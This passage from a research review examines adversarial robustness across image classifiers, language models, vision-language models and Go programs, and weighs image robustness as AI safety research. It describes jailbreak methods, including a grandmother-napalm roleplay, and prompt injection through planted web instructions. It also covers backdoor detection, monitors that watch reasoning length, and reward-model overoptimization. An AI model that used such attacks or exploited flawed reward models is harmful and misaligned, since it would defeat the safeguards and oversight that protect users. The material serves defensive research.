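For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the probability threshold with a similarity score of at least 0.6. At full image size, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 and was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The problem therefore extends beyond networks trained on fixed labels. But photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple descriptions, so the 0.6 threshold excludes most of the images that CLIP recognises in normal use.

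### Does robustness require low dimension?

The correlation across 18 networks does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, and nobody had trained any of these networks specifically to reduce the dimension.

The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. The search starts from noise, and a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the final image is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the figure for the undefended network. If the search started from photographs of other classes instead, it would end with barely altered photographs, and the ratio should be close to that of natural images. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search has to move, which is a measure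 of robustness. Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from photographs and found similar distances to the manifold, but they did not use this check to validate the dimensions.

The definition also depends on confidence, although robustness does not. Multiplying all of a robust network's class scores by 100 would not change its labels or its robust accuracy. But it would push most images above 90% confidence for some class, so searches would stop sooner and the measured dimension would probably rise. A low dimension in this sense therefore cannot be strictly necessary for robustness. The fixed threshold also affects the comparison between networks, because robust ones are typically only 60–70% confident on test images they classify correctly.

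Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random among images with n pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For large ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as d increases. But the formula also depends on R. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 has a squared distance of about 467, almost as large as the 512 for a single point. A set can therefore have every possible dimension and still be far from most images. Even a squared distance of 50 corresponds to an ℓ₂ change of about 7, four times what an attacker can make at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

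A robust network must give the same label to every image within the budget around a photograph. Those images vary in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images that share a label must have full dimension. People also recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, so the natural images in the comparison are only a small part of what people would call a cat. A robust network needs each class's region to lie at a distance from images of other classes.

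The measurements show that networks confidently label vast numbers of meaningless images, and that robust networks do so less readily. To test whether lower-dimensional manifolds make networks more robust, researchers could train networks to have such manifolds without using adversarial examples, then measure their robustness with adaptive attacks.

### Compatible and competing explanations

Several of these explanations fit together. Near-linearity describes how small changes accumulate, and fragile features explain why the network is sensitive to them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that their theory also implies Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion that a robust network needs more images, because it has to ignore fragile features and so learns less from each image. Reliance on fragile features could also explain large perceptual manifolds, since the network would recognise noise that contains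 those features. Salvatore and colleagues object that this would not explain why the whole manifold shrinks in robust networks. But adversarial training might shrink the whole manifold because it discourages all fragile features together.

Bugs and fragile features can also coexist, as Nakkiran's results show, but their relative importance is unknown. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as separate categories for this reason. Researchers could test which matters more by training ordinary networks on increasing numbers of images, each shown only once, and repeating the next-class experiment at every size. If attacks mostly exploit accidents of a particular training set, networks should become harder to fool as the data grow. If attacks mostly exploit useful features, the networks should stay vulnerable, and new networks trained on their adversarial examples should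 still learn the true classes. CLIP's vulnerability supports the fragile-features explanation, but CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in too many ways to settle the question.

The two explanations that really conflict are a shortage of data and a geometric limit, because only a geometric limit would stop adversarial training from improving as data became plentiful. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated that accuracy with perfect synthetic images would plateau close to their estimate of human accuracy. If they are right, any limit on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget is close to human performance, and most of the present gap between classifiers and people comes from the data and the training methods.

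## What carries over to language models, vision-language models and game-playing agents

Image classifiers are small and simple compared with the systems most people now use. Tools developed for classifiers might still help with language models, vision-language models and game-playing agents, because these are also neural networks and attackers have fooled all three kinds. But language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. An open-ended answer also has no label to check it against.

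### Adversarial training on text

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier rejected any sentence in which a character got hurt. An adversarial example was any text that described an injury but got past the classifier. No norm limited the attacker, and only a person could say whether a sentence really described an injury, so the attackers were mostly people:

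1. Train the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets.
2. Pay contractors to write injuries that the classifier misses, and add 1,492 of their snippets to the training data.
3. Have another language model, GPT-3, paraphrase these, and add 12,514 paraphrases that still fool the classifier.
4. Give the contractors software that suggests changes of wording, and add 4,904 more snippets.

Each time, Ziegler and colleagues removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount. They then measured how long contractors needed to find a new adversarial example:

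| Classifier | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but did not stop them. The remaining failures were usually milder, such as a death the text only implied. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the classifier themselves, so the times in the table partly reflect the contractors' skill. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones almost as often, which suggests the training left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

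On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. It apparently did not do so for this story classifier, although two errors are too few to detect a small change.

The main obstacle was producing enough attacks. PGD produces a new attack on every training image in a few steps, whereas contractors took an average of at least 13 minutes per example. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to do the contractors' job. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so these attacks may be much easier to produce now.

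### Three defences for Go programs

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though the same adversary loses to human amateurs. It exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge the safety of its own stones when they form a ring. KataGo has this weakness even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the rules limit every move, the winner is clear, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

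In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Go has no perturbation budget, so they instead defined a robust program as one that should not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid. Training an adversary to beat it should also take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer before each move.

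In the first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of the training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions that showed the attack. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design had caused the blind spot.

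All three failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates at two levels of search by the defended program. (The two figures in a row come from different adversaries and, for the first defence, from successive versions of KataGo.)

| Defence | 512 search steps per move | 65,536 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions | 91% | 56% |
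| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

The two adversaries that won at 512 steps needed about 6% and less than 5% of the computation used to train their targets. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 steps needed 26%. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original ring attack, which people can learn to avoid after a short explanation.

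The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096 steps, while the original attack had beaten undefended KataGo 97% of the time at that setting. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program soon beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

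Image classifiers failed in a similar way when researchers trained them only on one-step attacks. Training against PGD gives some protection against other attacks in the permitted region around an image, because PGD can search that whole region. In Go, by contrast, each round supplied a single strategy, and the program learned to beat it without learning the general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate them.

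### Training on perturbed activations

One proposal for cheaper attacks is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations instead of its input. Split the network into early layers h and later layers g. The objective is then the one for images, with the perturbation moved inside:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

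Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training in 2024 as a defence against failure modes that developers have not foreseen. The attack perturbs the model's activations, so the developer doesn't have to imagine the text that would cause a failure. Activations are continuous, so the attack can follow gradients, as it can with images, and ε again limits the size of the perturbation. For a language model, y could be the reply that the developer wants.

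The drawback is that ε no longer describes anything a user could do. A perturbed activation may correspond to no possible text, in which case the network learns to resist an attack that cannot happen. Some texts may also move the activations by more than ε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, include the method among defences whose security nobody can quantify, and note that the first evaluations of some of them overestimated their robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes attacks on activations as an unrealistic threat, since they need access to the weights, but an efficient way to look for weaknesses during development.

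### Why robust accuracy has no direct counterpart

Measuring robust accuracy requires a correct label for every image and a limit on what the attacker may change. In most work on language models, researchers instead measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model produce harmful content.

A norm ball limits how far an attacker may change an image, because a large enough change can alter the correct label. An attacker who edits a picture of a cat until it shows a dog has not fooled the classifier. Instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound to put on a language model's input. Some attackers can even retrain the model. Retraining an image classifier would prove nothing, since anyone can train one to be wrong, but retraining a language model works for an attacker who wants one piece of dangerous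 information and does not care what else the model forgets.

Harm is also harder to recognise than a wrong label, and even people often cannot tell whether a set of instructions would work. Researchers therefore usually use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges. And if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will score well partly because the two models make the same mistakes.

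Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded matter most when a defence is good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A judge correctly labels 18 of them as successes but also mislabels 5% of the 980 failures, adding 49 false successes. The reported success rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. If a better defence halves the real successes to 10, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%.

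Aggregate scores can reflect design choices as well as robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* gives the example of benchmarks that count copying protected text as a security failure. Some models were never trained to avoid copying such text, and do so without any attack.

The usual checks on an evaluation don't carry over well either. An attack that can change an image without limit must succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet they often fail even against undefended models, because text is discrete and gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. In the studies that both position papers cite, human experts found harmful inputs that the automatic methods missed. Adaptive attacks on language models have therefore required a lot of human work,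 so fewer outsiders can re-test a published defence.

Certificates are even harder to carry over. Proofs about image classifiers already work only for networks much smaller than the largest ones, and they require a precisely defined set of permitted input changes.

Both papers recommend working on smaller problems with exact answers. One suggestion is to train a model to withhold a key unless the user supplies a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could measure without a judge whether a method finds it. The obvious objection is that researchers may learn little about real attacks from such exercises, which was also the complaint about norm balls. Some researchers think that the field has moved on from a toy problem to the real one, and that measurement is harder as a result. Others argue that the new task is easier in one respect, because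 the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer every input correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that a rule such as "never reveal it" is hard to define or test.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

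1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that allows this calculation. Forty people tried to make OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, break its content rules. The model ran at five levels of reasoning, and the attackers did not know which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so p was about 9.1% and 4.4% respectively. The formula gives the other rows below.

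| | Lowest reasoning level | Highest reasoning level |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| Success within 1 attempt | 9% | 4% |
| Success within 10 attempts | 61% | 36% |
| Success within 25 attempts | 91% | 68% |
| Success within 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 99% |

The extra reasoning halves an attacker's chance of success on one attempt but makes almost no difference over a hundred. This calculation crudely assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, while some requests may be much harder than average, which lowers them. But the general pattern holds for any defence that sometimes fails, which is why a success rate for one attempt cannot replace robust accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

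Zaremba and colleagues also used a measure closer to the worst case. They tried 35 known attacks on each of 60 prohibited requests, and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the answers to each request. More reasoning made the models more robust by this measure too.

Rando and colleagues apply the same distinction to progress. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think worst-case security has barely improved. A developer who can limit the number of attempts has some control over whether average or worst-case security matters. At the 4.4% rate, an attacker whose account is closed after five attempts succeeds about 20% of the time, unless they open another account.

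### Pictures as a way in

Vision-language models are vulnerable to the same kind of gradient attacks as image classifiers, because pixel values are continuous. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks on openly available models. The strongest text attack made GPT-2, which had no safety training, produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84% of cases, but it succeeded in only 8% of cases against Vicuna, which was trained to avoid such output.

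The 8% figure reflected a weak attack, not a robust model, much as the early figures for defensive distillation had. Carlini and colleagues showed this by building test cases in which they knew that a harmful input existed, and the text attacks still failed to find it. When they altered images instead, they could make vision-language models produce harmful text that the models would normally avoid. They concluded that safety training that does not account for optimised inputs is unlikely to withstand them.

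Adversarial training carries over to vision-language models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on attacked pictures from a standard question-answering test. The version with no adversarial training scored 0%. FARE, whose vision encoder (the part that turns pictures into numbers for the language model) was trained briefly on attacked images, scored 23%. Delta2, which had adversarial training throughout, on a very large collection of web images, scored 61%.

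The loss in clean accuracy also carried over. On 200 unaltered photographs with 30 possible answers each, the ordinary LLaVA identified 69.5%, FARE 61.5% and Delta2 62.0%.

### Which attacks transfer

An attacker without access to a model's weights has to rely on attacks that transfer from another model. Adversarial pictures transfer between image classifiers, as adversarial texts do between language models. But two studies in 2024 found that pictures optimised to make one vision-language model produce harmful text mostly failed on others. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that attacks on the data that models share can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation usually cannot.

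The argument starts with two networks that always give the same output. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input. The second rotates both the representation and the weights, so the rotations cancel. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds δ directly to each network's representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second change is typically about 1/√H as large as the first (1.6% for H = 4,096) and equally likely to be in either direction.

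Experiments on real networks mostly agreed. Gupta and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Adversarial changes to the images transferred between the classifiers, but changes to the internal layers rarely did. Optimised changes to the internal inputs of language models did not transfer either. Text attacks on vision-language models did transfer, though their success rate on other models ranged from 0% to 100%.

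To apply the theory to images, Gupta and colleagues have to treat an image as a change to the representation rather than as data. They argue that text is the native input of a vision-language model because designers typically build one by attaching a vision encoder to a language model. This is plausible, and they found that image attacks could transfer between models with similar internal representations of images.

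Transferred pictures can still fool vision-language models. Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that Dong and colleagues optimised against several substitute models at ε = 16/255, made GPT-4V misidentify the object 45% of the time. Attacks that make a model misname an object seem to transfer much more easily than attacks that make it write harmful text. The first kind only has to cause a mistake in the vision encoder that other encoders share, whereas the second has to steer a particular language model through a particular encoder.

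### More computation before answering

Scaling up ordinary training has done little for robustness. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether letting a model reason for longer would do more. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems containing a passage that an attacker controlled and that the models were told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

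When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the model searched for an answer on a web page that contained planted instructions. Reasoning also makes models better at ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training often makes them worse.

Extra reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, another model rewrote prohibited requests until it got a useful reply, and it succeeded within a few attempts however much the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to requests whose answers did not clearly break the rules, rather than to a lack of robustness. That may be right, but the judge and the model were applying different standards, which makes robustness hard to measure. Attackers can also try to weaken this defence by making the model reason less, although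 a monitor could notice unusually short reasoning.

The image test gave the weakest results. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on the Attack-Bard pictures and reported that accuracy rose with more reasoning. McDonald and colleagues gave the same results as the attacker's success rate, which fell only from 46% to 39%. If the vision encoder has already encoded a weevil as something else, reasoning about its output can recover only part of the lost information.

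McDonald and colleagues therefore proposed that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. They tested the three versions of LLaVA on the 200 Attack-Bard pictures, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
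| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning added 6.5 points on attacked pictures for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11.0 for the robust ones. Only the robust models' gains were statistically significant at the chosen 1% level, but with 200 pictures, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 could easily be chance. Delta2's results also have a simpler explanation, which is that the attack had no effect on it, so reasoning helped as much as it does on clean pictures. That is an advantage of a robust encoder, but not evidence that reasoning itself resists attacks.

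A white-box test supports the hypothesis better. McDonald and colleagues attacked each model with PGD at ε = 64/255 and counted the steps until it gave the attacker's answer. They then added an instruction to disregard conflicting evidence in the picture and a true description of the object, which they repeated five times. The average number of steps rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA and from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE, but from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The added text slowed the attacks, but this doesn't show that they would eventually fail, and each attack was stopped after 100 steps. The budget is also so large that some successful attacks on Delta2 redrew a football as a cube, so the model was partly right to say "cube".

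Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, checked the text results on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Longer reasoning made these models more robust too, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. But when the attacker could see the reasoning, more computation consistently made the models less robust. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the reasoning hidden, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning.

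### Classifiers that guard a language model

Developers often place separate classifiers around a language model. An input classifier scores the request, an output classifier scores the answer, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. These classifiers resemble the detectors of adversarial images, nearly all of which failed when the attacker knew about them.

Detection may work better on text than on images. An adversarial picture of a cat looks like any other picture of a cat, so an image detector has to find a trace of the attack. A harmful answer differs in meaning from a harmless one, and a classifier can learn to recognise that difference however the attacker obtained the answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* cites strong empirical results for such classifiers and treats them as an opportunity that image research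 never had. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have protected users, but worry that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

The injury classifier of Ziegler and colleagues is an output classifier whose strict threshold caused many false alarms. It blocked any sentence it scored above about 0.2%. On 100,033 test snippets, of which 2,447 described injuries, the final version missed two injuries but blocked 24.5% of the harmless snippets, or about 23,900. That is roughly ten false alarms for every correct one.

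The false alarms did little damage in this system because the story generator could try again. It had to discard 50–60% of its sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, preferring them 49.4% of the time. When a classifier screens users' requests instead, each false alarm leaves a harmless question unanswered, so its threshold has to be far more lenient and it will miss more attacks. An output classifier can be stricter wherever the model can write a second answer that serves the user equally well.

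Mechanistic anomaly detection instead examines the model's internal activations. The developer records them on inputs where the model's behaviour is trustworthy, then flags an input if the model seems to reach its answer in an unusual way. Suppose a model with a backdoor approves a loan because the application contains a secret phrase. The application and the approval may both look normal, but the activations could differ from those in approvals that depend on income. The Mahalanobis score for images is a simpler, related method that measures how unusual an image's features are.

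Image anomaly detectors often flagged familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, and a detector of unusual activations could likewise raise false alarms about honest but uncommon requests. Attackers can also optimise an image until its activations look normal. Rando and colleagues draw a parallel with defences that look for signs of harmful behaviour in a language model's representations, and cite work showing that these defences do not reliably prevent such behaviour. A backdoor that arose during training may be easier to detect than a deliberate attack, if nobody has optimised it against the detector.

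### The tools compared

| Tool | What transferred | What did not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on text | Attackers needed about twice as long | Protection against all attacks; cheap automatic attacks for training | Ziegler and colleagues: one simple task, human attackers |
| Adversarial training in Go | Cheap protection against known attacks | Protection against newly trained adversaries | Tseng and colleagues: three defences, all beaten |
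| Adversarial training on a vision-language model's pictures | Large gains under attack, with some loss of clean accuracy | Protection for text inputs, which it does not address | McDonald and colleagues: three versions of one model |
| Training on perturbed activations | Gradients and a budget | A budget that describes what a user can do | Mainly argument, from Rando and colleagues and others |
| Robust accuracy | The aim of measuring the worst case | Labels, norm bounds and reliable automatic attacks | Two position papers; attempt counts from Zaremba and colleagues |
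| Transfer attacks | Text attacks between models; pictures that cause misidentification | Most pictures meant to produce harmful text | Gupta and colleagues: a proof for a simple case and experiments on three kinds of model |
| Extra computation before answering | Large gains on text with clear rules | Gains under ambiguous rules or with visible reasoning; only small gains on attacked pictures | Zaremba and colleagues, with checks by Wu, Xiang and colleagues and McDonald and colleagues |
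| Detection | Classifiers that judge the meaning of text | Low false-alarm rates at strict thresholds | Ziegler and colleagues: 2 of 2,447 injuries missed, 24.5% of harmless text blocked |

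## The arguments for and against image robustness as AI safety research

The tools of image robustness have only partly carried over to larger systems. People who count the field as AI safety research still give three reasons: failures on images predict failures on human values, training optimises a system against whatever scores it, much as an attacker would, and safety depends on how systems behave in the worst case. Critics reply that the threat models are unrealistic, the datasets are small, and robustness will come anyway as models become more capable.

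### How robustness joined the safety agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing a system from earning reward without doing the intended task, supervising it when human feedback is expensive, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Anomaly detection came under the last of these, because a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation can act cautiously or ask for help. The paper discussed adversarial examples only briefly, as one way a learned reward could go wrong.

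Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues gave both subjects more prominence. Robustness became one of four main problems and covered rare, extreme events as well as deliberate attacks. Anomaly detection came under monitoring. (The other two problems were alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which AI operates.)

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found strong growth in research on adversarial robustness, which they classed as technical AI safety. But they attributed the growth mainly to near-term applications such as transport and medicine, and considered value alignment the most important subject in the long term. The number of papers is therefore poor evidence that researchers were working on the problems set out in the agendas.

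### Failure on images as a forecast about values

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An adversarial example shows that a network has learned a different concept from the one people meant to teach it.
2. Aligning an AI system with human values also means teaching it concepts, such as harm and honesty, that have to hold over an enormous range of inputs.
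3. Those concepts are at least as hard to learn as "cat".
4. More than a decade of work has not produced networks that recognise cats as reliably as people do.
5. Developers should therefore expect present methods to fail on values too.

Even the most robust networks confidently label some meaningless noise as familiar objects, which is good evidence that their concepts differ from people's. It is less clear how much we can infer about a system's aims from a flaw in its perception, since people are fooled by optical illusions and can still hold decent values. One reply, which seems correct, is that a system acts on what it perceives, so a faulty concept of harm can lead it to do harm while pursuing the right goal. However, inputs that trigger such faults are extremely rare unless a person or program searches for them.

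It is also uncertain whether values are harder to learn than cats, and Salvatore and colleagues claim only that they "may be". People disagree about values, and no dataset has the correct answer for every case. On the other hand, an unsure assistant can decline or ask a question, while a classifier in the standard tests has to pick a label.

Language models offer more direct evidence than images. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that fine-tuning makes them helpful and harmless in ordinary use but fails under attack. He ties this weakness to their useful ability to learn a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, which some research suggests works like temporary training. He cites a study in which retraining a model on as few as 100 harmful questions and answers made it break its rules in over 99% of tests. If a prompt acts like training, a prompt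 full of harmful examples should also undo the model's alignment, and models that accept longer prompts let an attacker include more of them. Attackers also exploit conflicts between the norms a model has learned. One attacker asked a model to play the user's late grandmother, who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime, so that being helpful meant giving the recipe.

Millière acknowledges that the research comparing prompts to training relies mostly on toy models. If his explanation is nevertheless right, it weakens the forecast from images, because an ordinary image classifier does not learn new tasks from its input and has no conflicting norms. Its failures must then have a different cause, and fixing them might not help language models. In both cases, though, a method works on ordinary inputs and fails once somebody searches for inputs that break it. That is a good reason to distrust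 alignment methods that nobody has seriously attacked, but it does not show that all of them will fail.

Image robustness remains unsolved, but it has improved. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the standard budget has risen from 44% in 2017 to about 75%, while people would score roughly 90%. Forecasts based on the history of image robustness should account for both this progress and the remaining gap.

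### Training as an attack on the reward model

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores. The second argument for robustness research concerns this arrangement:

1. A reward model is a neural network, so it gives some bad answers high scores.
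2. Training searches for high-scoring answers, much as an attacker searches for a change that raises a classifier's loss.
3. The harder the search, the more of those bad answers it finds.
4. Reward models, and other networks that oversee AI systems, therefore need to be robust to the systems they judge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising answers for a reward model's score affects their quality. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of a good answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

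They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far either had moved the distribution of answers by its KL divergence from the original, and defined d as the square root of that divergence. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, which starts at zero, closely followed these curves:

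best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the proxy's score keeps rising. Here is an example with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
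| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and sampling more than that makes the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. This makes the formula much more convincing than one fitted afterwards.

Later work supports the general shape of the reinforcement-learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a new law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

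One question in the 2022 experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "a sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was "a tornado", which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. Among 30,000, the top answer was "a pothole", which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge, so the gold model is evidently imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people really want.

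### Where the comparison with an attacker fails

The curves show that optimising against a learned score can eventually make results worse. They are weaker evidence that the cause resembles an adversarial example, since part of the effect is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy will then average only 1 point above average on the gold score, but more selection still improves the answers. Noise of this kind cannot explain the decline after the peak, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

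This explanation makes the decline look more like an out-of-distribution failure than an attack. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. Extrapolating the curves to a capable system that tries to deceive its overseer would therefore leave out the danger that worries safety researchers most.

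Another difference is that an image attacker has to stay within ε of a particular picture, whereas a language model in training can write anything. Many of the model's changes are real improvements, which is why the gold score rises at first. KL divergence is not a substitute for ε. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change could greatly alter behaviour.

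A more practical objection is that the developer controls this "attacker" and can stop it. Gao and colleagues also calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. However, both remedies require fresh human judgements, because the proxy score does not show when the gold score has peaked. Where people cannot judge the answers reliably, the developer would not know when to stop.

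Even if reward models need to be robust, image research may not make them so. In these experiments, β fell when the proxy was larger, and more training data also improved the gold scores. Both are ordinary ways to improve a network that did not come from research on adversarial examples. The Go experiments are more relevant to the argument, because a trained adversary found and exploited flaws in a far stronger player, but adversarial training did not remove those flaws.

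### Worst cases and average accuracy

The third argument is that some systems could do serious harm through a single failure, and a deliberate search can find some of the rare failures that average accuracy cannot rule out. This argument does not require any similarity between images and values. In their 2023 paper on aligned language models, Carlini and colleagues use adversarial examples mainly to measure worst-case behaviour rather than to imitate a real attacker. They give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers may want to know how it copes with the worst situation even if nobody would try to make it crash.

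It is easy to show how little an average can rule out. If a system passes n independent random tests without a failure, the failure rate p could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 successful tests, the system might still fail 3 times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that is 300 failures.

It is doubtful that the worst case within a norm ball represents the worst case a system will face. A car's worst situation may involve snow, glare or a fallen sign, none of which is a small change to pixel values. Researchers could instead search for the worst case within a more realistic set of changes. This is a good reply, but it supports the field's methods, such as adaptive attacks, more than its usual scores.

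Another difficulty is that a system may never encounter its worst-case inputs if nobody attacks it. Expected harm depends on how likely a failure is as well as how bad it would be. The argument for robustness research is therefore strongest where a person or an optimiser, such as a language model in training, is searching for failures. Otherwise, accuracy under rare natural conditions matters more.

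### Small datasets and unrealistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely need to make their changes to an image invisible, which weakens the practical case for the standard tests. This is a weaker objection to the forecast drawn from image results, because that forecast is about what networks have learned rather than who might exploit it.

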